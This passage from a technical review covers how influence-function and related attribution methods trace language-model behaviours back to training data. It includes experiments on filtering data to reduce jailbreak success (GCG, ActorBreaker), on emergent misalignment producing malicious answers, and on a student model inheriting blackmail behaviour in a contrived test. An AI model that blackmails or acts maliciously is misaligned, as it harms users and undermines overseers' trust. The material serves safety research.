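| Same type of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Same hidden trigger phrase, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
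| Same hidden trigger phrase, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

Group membership is not always a good test of influence, since an example about joy might also teach a model how to label anger. But the harmful examples clearly changed the model's behavior. Llama 2 complied with under 1% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with about 90% when the harmful ones were added. The gradient-based methods still usually failed to rank the harmful examples first.

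The choice of target text may partly explain why irrelevant passages score highly. For a request about insider trading, DataInf's top-ranked example was a harmless list of ways to recycle paper. The answer to the insider trading request was also a numbered list of advice, and most of the tokens in both lists have little to do with the decision to comply with a harmful request. An attribution score for the whole answer could therefore mainly reflect its format, much as averaging scores over a document can hide the few tokens that state a fact. One way to test this would be to score only the first words of the answer.

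In one of their three explanations, Li and colleagues argue that the damped inverse Hessian, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, is close to $I/\lambda$ in a large model, so the influence function becomes a plain dot product. This fits their results, in which methods with and without a Hessian often had similar scores. Wei and colleagues also found that DataInf behaves almost exactly like a dot product. But the argument does not apply to every direction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the inverse multiplies a flat direction by 10 and a direction with a curvature of 10 by only 0.099. A good approximation of the inverse Hessian can therefore still make a large difference, as it did in the GPT-2 tests of LoRIF.

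They also point out that the original formula assumes the model has converged, which may not be true of fine-tuned models. They found that the accuracy of gradient-based methods was unstable during fine-tuning.

Their third explanation is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples made it comply with harmful requests. The length of a parameter change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, because it is the dot product of the change and the target's gradient. If that gradient is $(1, 0)$, a change of $(0.13, 0)$ gives a nonzero score and a change of $(0, 0.13)$ gives a score of zero, although both have the same length.

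RepSim does not succeed on every task either. On CATT, its average recall was 0.10 for functions, 0.14 for sorting rules and zero with distractors. Many groups in the table consist of examples that ask for the same kind of task or contain the same phrase, so the examples in a group should have similar representations. CATT's questions look quite different from the documents that answer them and almost the same as the distractors.

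Other comparisons also suggest that the best method depends on the task. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method did best on every task, simple methods that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough, and results depended on details of the evaluation. The benchmark was designed to reduce the advantage that shared words give to a keyword search. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 does worse than influence functions on this benchmark, although it did better than them in Chang and colleagues' search for statements of facts.

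## What happens when the highest-scoring passages are changed

Developers often look for influential passages in order to change the training data, and making those changes also tests the attribution scores. If the scores are right, removing, reweighting or rewriting the highest-scoring passages should change the model's behaviour more than doing the same to random ones. The random comparison matters because almost any change to the data has some effect. Deleting a tenth of the examples, for instance, leaves the model with less training whichever ones are deleted.

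### Noisy scores and useful groups

An intervention on a group can succeed even when individual scores are unreliable, because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose documents about one topic have an average true effect of 0.02, documents about another have 0.01, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If we compare the scores of one document from each topic, they are in the right order only 51% of the time. If we average the scores of 10,000 documents from each, the averages are in the right order 99% of the time. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the documents share. If a method overrates every numbered list, a group with many lists will score too highly no matter how large the group is.

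Changing the highest-scoring passages can also have little effect when the scores are right. The model may learn the same thing from the remaining passages, or the behaviour may come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. Suppose half of a model's answers show a behaviour that comes entirely from fine-tuning, and the top tenth of examples contribute twice as much as the average. If the contributions add up, removing those examples lowers the rate from 50% to 40%, while removing a random tenth lowers it to 45%. With 100 test answers per model, the standard error of that 5-point difference is about 7 points, so an experimenter would probably miss it.

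### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how changing fine-tuning examples affects abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each example affected the probability of 300 abstaining responses, then selected the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 2.5% of the data. They deleted each set, counted it twice, or kept its instructions and replaced the responses. After each change, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

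Deleting the passages or counting them twice had weak, inconsistent effects across four models, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
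|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples raised abstention by 7 to 21 points, compared with 0 to 5 points for random ones, which supports the scores. The larger effect of rewriting compared with deletion is little evidence for them, because rewriting changes training more. The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% after rewriting the lowest-scoring examples.

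Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, this time with refusals of harmful requests. The model trained on the original data scored 84.1 on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores mean a safer model.

| Change | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Count twice | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
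| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Counting the highest-scoring examples twice should have made the model safer, but its safety score fell slightly. Deleting random examples lowered the safety score more than deleting the highest-scoring ones. Discouraging refusal in the highest-scoring examples lowered it by 42.5 points, about twice as much as doing so in random ones. The difference varied between tests. On harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the safety score fell from 79.2 to 33.4 with the highest-scoring examples and to 34.6 with random ones.

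Influence functions help explain why rewriting is stronger. Deletion takes away only the original example's estimated removal effect, while replacing example $z$ with a rewritten version $z'$ changes the target's log-probability by about

$$ \frac{1}{N}\,g_q^\top H^{-1}(g_{z'}-g_z)$$

Suppose the original example adds 0.001 nats to the target's log-probability and the rewritten one would add 0.010. Deleting the original then lowers the log-probability by 0.001, counting it twice raises it by 0.001, and replacing it with the rewritten version raises it by 0.009. The original may add little because the model already predicts its response well, whereas the model can still learn a lot from the new response.

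Under the formula, an example's score predicts the effect of its original response. Rewriting discards that response, so the rewriting experiment does not test the prediction. In a comparison on OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, worked about as well as taking sign into account. Luo and colleagues found that examples at both ends of the ranking tend to involve unanswerable questions. The scores were therefore useful for choosing where to teach abstention, but deletion and reweighting, which test the predicted effects directly, did not confirm those effects.

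A similar contrast appears in distillation, where developers train one model on responses written by another, called the teacher. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed two traits that the model had inherited from its original teacher, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping the same prompts did not remove them, probably because the model could still pick up the traits from the original teacher's other responses, while the new responses taught it to behave differently.

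### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee reported a broader set of failures in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC and a language model acting as a judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

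For most behaviours, no method did reliably better than removing documents at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce. Adding the top-ranked refusal examples to a training set of coding problems brought it back.

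Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours to some degree. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that the model had already learned them before fine-tuning, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant-style data would bring them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint, trained on less assistant-style text. If they are right, every example has a small and similar effect on these behaviours, so no small set would be worth removing even if the scores were perfect.

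Rosser and Lee also stripped the bold markers from training documents, but the model's answers contained as much bold text as before. This result is less certain, because a commenter on their post reported a quick replication in which removing bold from the right documents did help.

### Attribution to a trait

All of these methods need a target, and a trait such as malice is hard to capture in one text. A score for a particular malicious answer may depend mainly on its subject or layout. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer's log-probability with a measure of the trait inside the model. At a chosen layer, the model represents a text $x$ by a vector of numbers called activations, $a(x)$. Researchers can find a direction $v$ in this space that separates examples of the trait from other text. The strength of the trait is then

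$$f_v(x) = v\cdot a(x)$$

With the sign chosen so that a positive score means the passage strengthens the trait, the influence function becomes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\;\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The minus sign appears because $f_v$ rises with the trait, while $g_z$ is the gradient of a loss. The method still runs the model on a test text, but it measures the trait in that text instead of the probability of the exact words.

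This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions by leaving parts out. By the chain rule, the passage's gradient is $J_z^\top b_z$, where $J_z$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters and $b_z$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. In the same way, the trait's gradient is $J_x^\top v$. Ignoring curvature and the factor $1/N$ gives

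$$-\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top b_z$$

Replacing $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity matrix leaves $-v\cdot b_z$, which is large when the training loss pushes the activations towards the trait. That push should roughly follow the difference between the activations for the training response, $y$, and for the response the model would have written itself, $y'$. This suggests a score called the projection difference:

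$$v\cdot\big[a(x_z,y)-a(x_z,y')\big]$$

Here $x_z$ is the training prompt. The fastest version, the vector filter, drops the model's own response and uses only $v\cdot a(x_z,y)$. Kowal and colleagues call these first-order approximations, but the discarded matrices are not guaranteed to be close to the identity, so the evidence for the approximations has to come from experiments.

Leaving the model's own response out of the score can reverse a ranking. Suppose passage A has a trait strength of 3.0 and the model's own response to the same prompt has 2.9. For passage B, the figures are 1.0 and −1.0. The vector filter uses only the passage's strength, so it ranks A first. The projection difference subtracts the response's strength, giving 0.1 for A and 2.0 for B, so it ranks B first. The model already writes responses like A, so training on A would change little.

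For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference took 142 and the vector filter took 57. The vector filter was over 20 times faster than the full method, whose time excludes preparing the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They used four fine-tuning sets, one each of malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken mathematics, and half of each set was harmless examples. They ranked the examples, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on filtered versions of the sets, and had a language model rate the models' answers for malice and flattery.

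Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the whole insecure-code set gave a malice score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like malice.

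On ordinary conversation data, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full set raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The lower malice score may come partly from using less data, because malice generally rose with the amount of training.

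### Filtering a large dataset for safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, for the ones responsible. They used a simplified version of LoRIF that drops the curvature correction and uses only the last four blocks of the network. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the method processed the whole dataset in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

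Reddy and colleagues compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe responses, removed the most similar 20% and fine-tuned four larger models on the rest. They then attacked each model with GCG, which adds an optimized string of text to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three seeds. He and colleagues' earlier gradient filter finds examples whose gradients resemble those of unsafe responses more than those of safe ones.

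| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | Earlier gradient filter | New gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The new filter did best on every model, with little loss of general ability. Compared with training on all the data, it lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, by 3 to 7 points. The scores came from a different, smaller model than the ones trained on the filtered data, so at least part of what they measured carries over between models.

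The group result doesn't show that each removal was right. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal of a harmful request. The scores may therefore partly reflect a text's subject. In other subsets the filter tended to remove simple coding tasks and transcripts with program errors, but Reddy and colleagues have not tested whether either type of text makes a model less safe.

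They also checked whether gradients connect insecure code with the broader misbehaviour it causes. In models already misaligned by such code, they compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 similar secure programs with those of the models' harmful answers. A random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. A filter that looks for openly harmful statements would miss this connection, because the programs contain none.

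### Pooling documents by topic and format

Pretraining data has no natural list of suspects to remove, and Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, considered scores for single documents too noisy to show which kinds of text support an ability. They sorted web documents from the training data of OLMo3-7B into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, such as literature in the form of a question-and-answer forum. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. The score of bin $k$ for a benchmark is the average over its documents $D_k$ and the benchmark's questions $Q$:

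$$\bar s_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{z\in D_k}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}s(z,q)$$

This describes a typical document in the bin. A rare kind of text can have a high average and still contribute little to the model overall.

The four benchmarks tested social reasoning (SocialIQA), scientific reasoning, knowledge of social science, and knowledge of science and mathematics. Technical documentation scored highly for all of them except SocialIQA, for which literature, social life and customer support scored highly. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any other benchmark's, while the other three benchmarks' scores correlated much more strongly with each other.

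One bin lowers that figure considerably. Literature in the format of customer support scored 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA and 7.31 below it for social-science knowledge. With 576 standardized scores, one score of 16 accounts for $16^2/576$, or 44%, of the variance. A correlation of 0.22 between these two benchmarks would rise to about 0.60 without that bin. SocialIQA differs in other ways too, since documents about social life scored positively only for that benchmark.

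To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to unlearn some documents, that is, to predict them less well, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents with unlearning random ones. They planned to use sets of 2,000 documents, but their main reported comparison uses the top 200. Unlearning the highest-scoring documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA significantly more than unlearning random ones. The evidence for such a difference was weak for science and mathematics knowledge, and there was no significant difference for social-science knowledge. For scientific reasoning, unlearning random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

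The comparison controls for topic, but it tests only how documents are ranked within a topic, not how the bins are ranked. To show that literature matters more to social reasoning than software does, for example, one would need to compare the damage from unlearning each. Unlearning also moves the parameters against the gradients of the chosen documents, so its effect is closer to a one-step effect in reverse than to a removal effect.

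Kowal and colleagues also grouped fine-tuning examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into recognizable features such as "criminality". They then removed all the examples that shared an influential feature. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence again changed the malice score more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions.

### When a simpler selector is enough

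If the harm is visible in the text, a language-model judge can outperform gradients by a wide margin. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to rank the examples by harmfulness, then removed the top 6,000. One method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Another, the activation method, compares how fine-tuning changes the model's activations on a training example with how it changes them on questions that bring out the bad behaviour.

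| Examples removed by | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Each percentage of misaligned answers is based on 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random choice is about the size of its standard error, and variation between training runs would add more uncertainty. The activation method removed fewer of the financial examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. The number of bad examples a method finds is an incomplete measure of its success, because some examples do more harm than others.

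Reddy and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Tulu 3, where gradients beat the judge on every model. Their judge looked for unsafe content, and harmless-looking examples contain little of it. Rosser and Lee instructed their judge to look for habits in the responses that could indirectly encourage a behaviour, so a judge with those instructions might have done better on Tulu 3. Neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the instructions.

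Probes work well when a trait has a clear direction in the activations and the training examples resemble the situations in which it appears. They are less useful for deciding where to teach something new. Luo and colleagues used a probe to find examples about unanswerable questions, then rewrote those examples as abstentions. This helped much less than rewriting the examples chosen by influence functions, probably because many of the probe's choices already contained abstentions. Influence functions also did better than TRAK, plain gradient dot products and selection by loss in that test, though only on the 1-billion-parameter model.

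Random choice is enough when the behaviour does not depend on any small part of the data, as with most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied. An investigator can check for this cheaply before scoring anything by fine-tuning on a narrow, unrelated slice of the data, such as coding problems. If the behaviour still appears in full, filtering out a few suspicious examples is unlikely to prevent it. Retraining took more time and money than scoring in Rosser and Lee's project, so ruling out such a filter early saves most of the expense.
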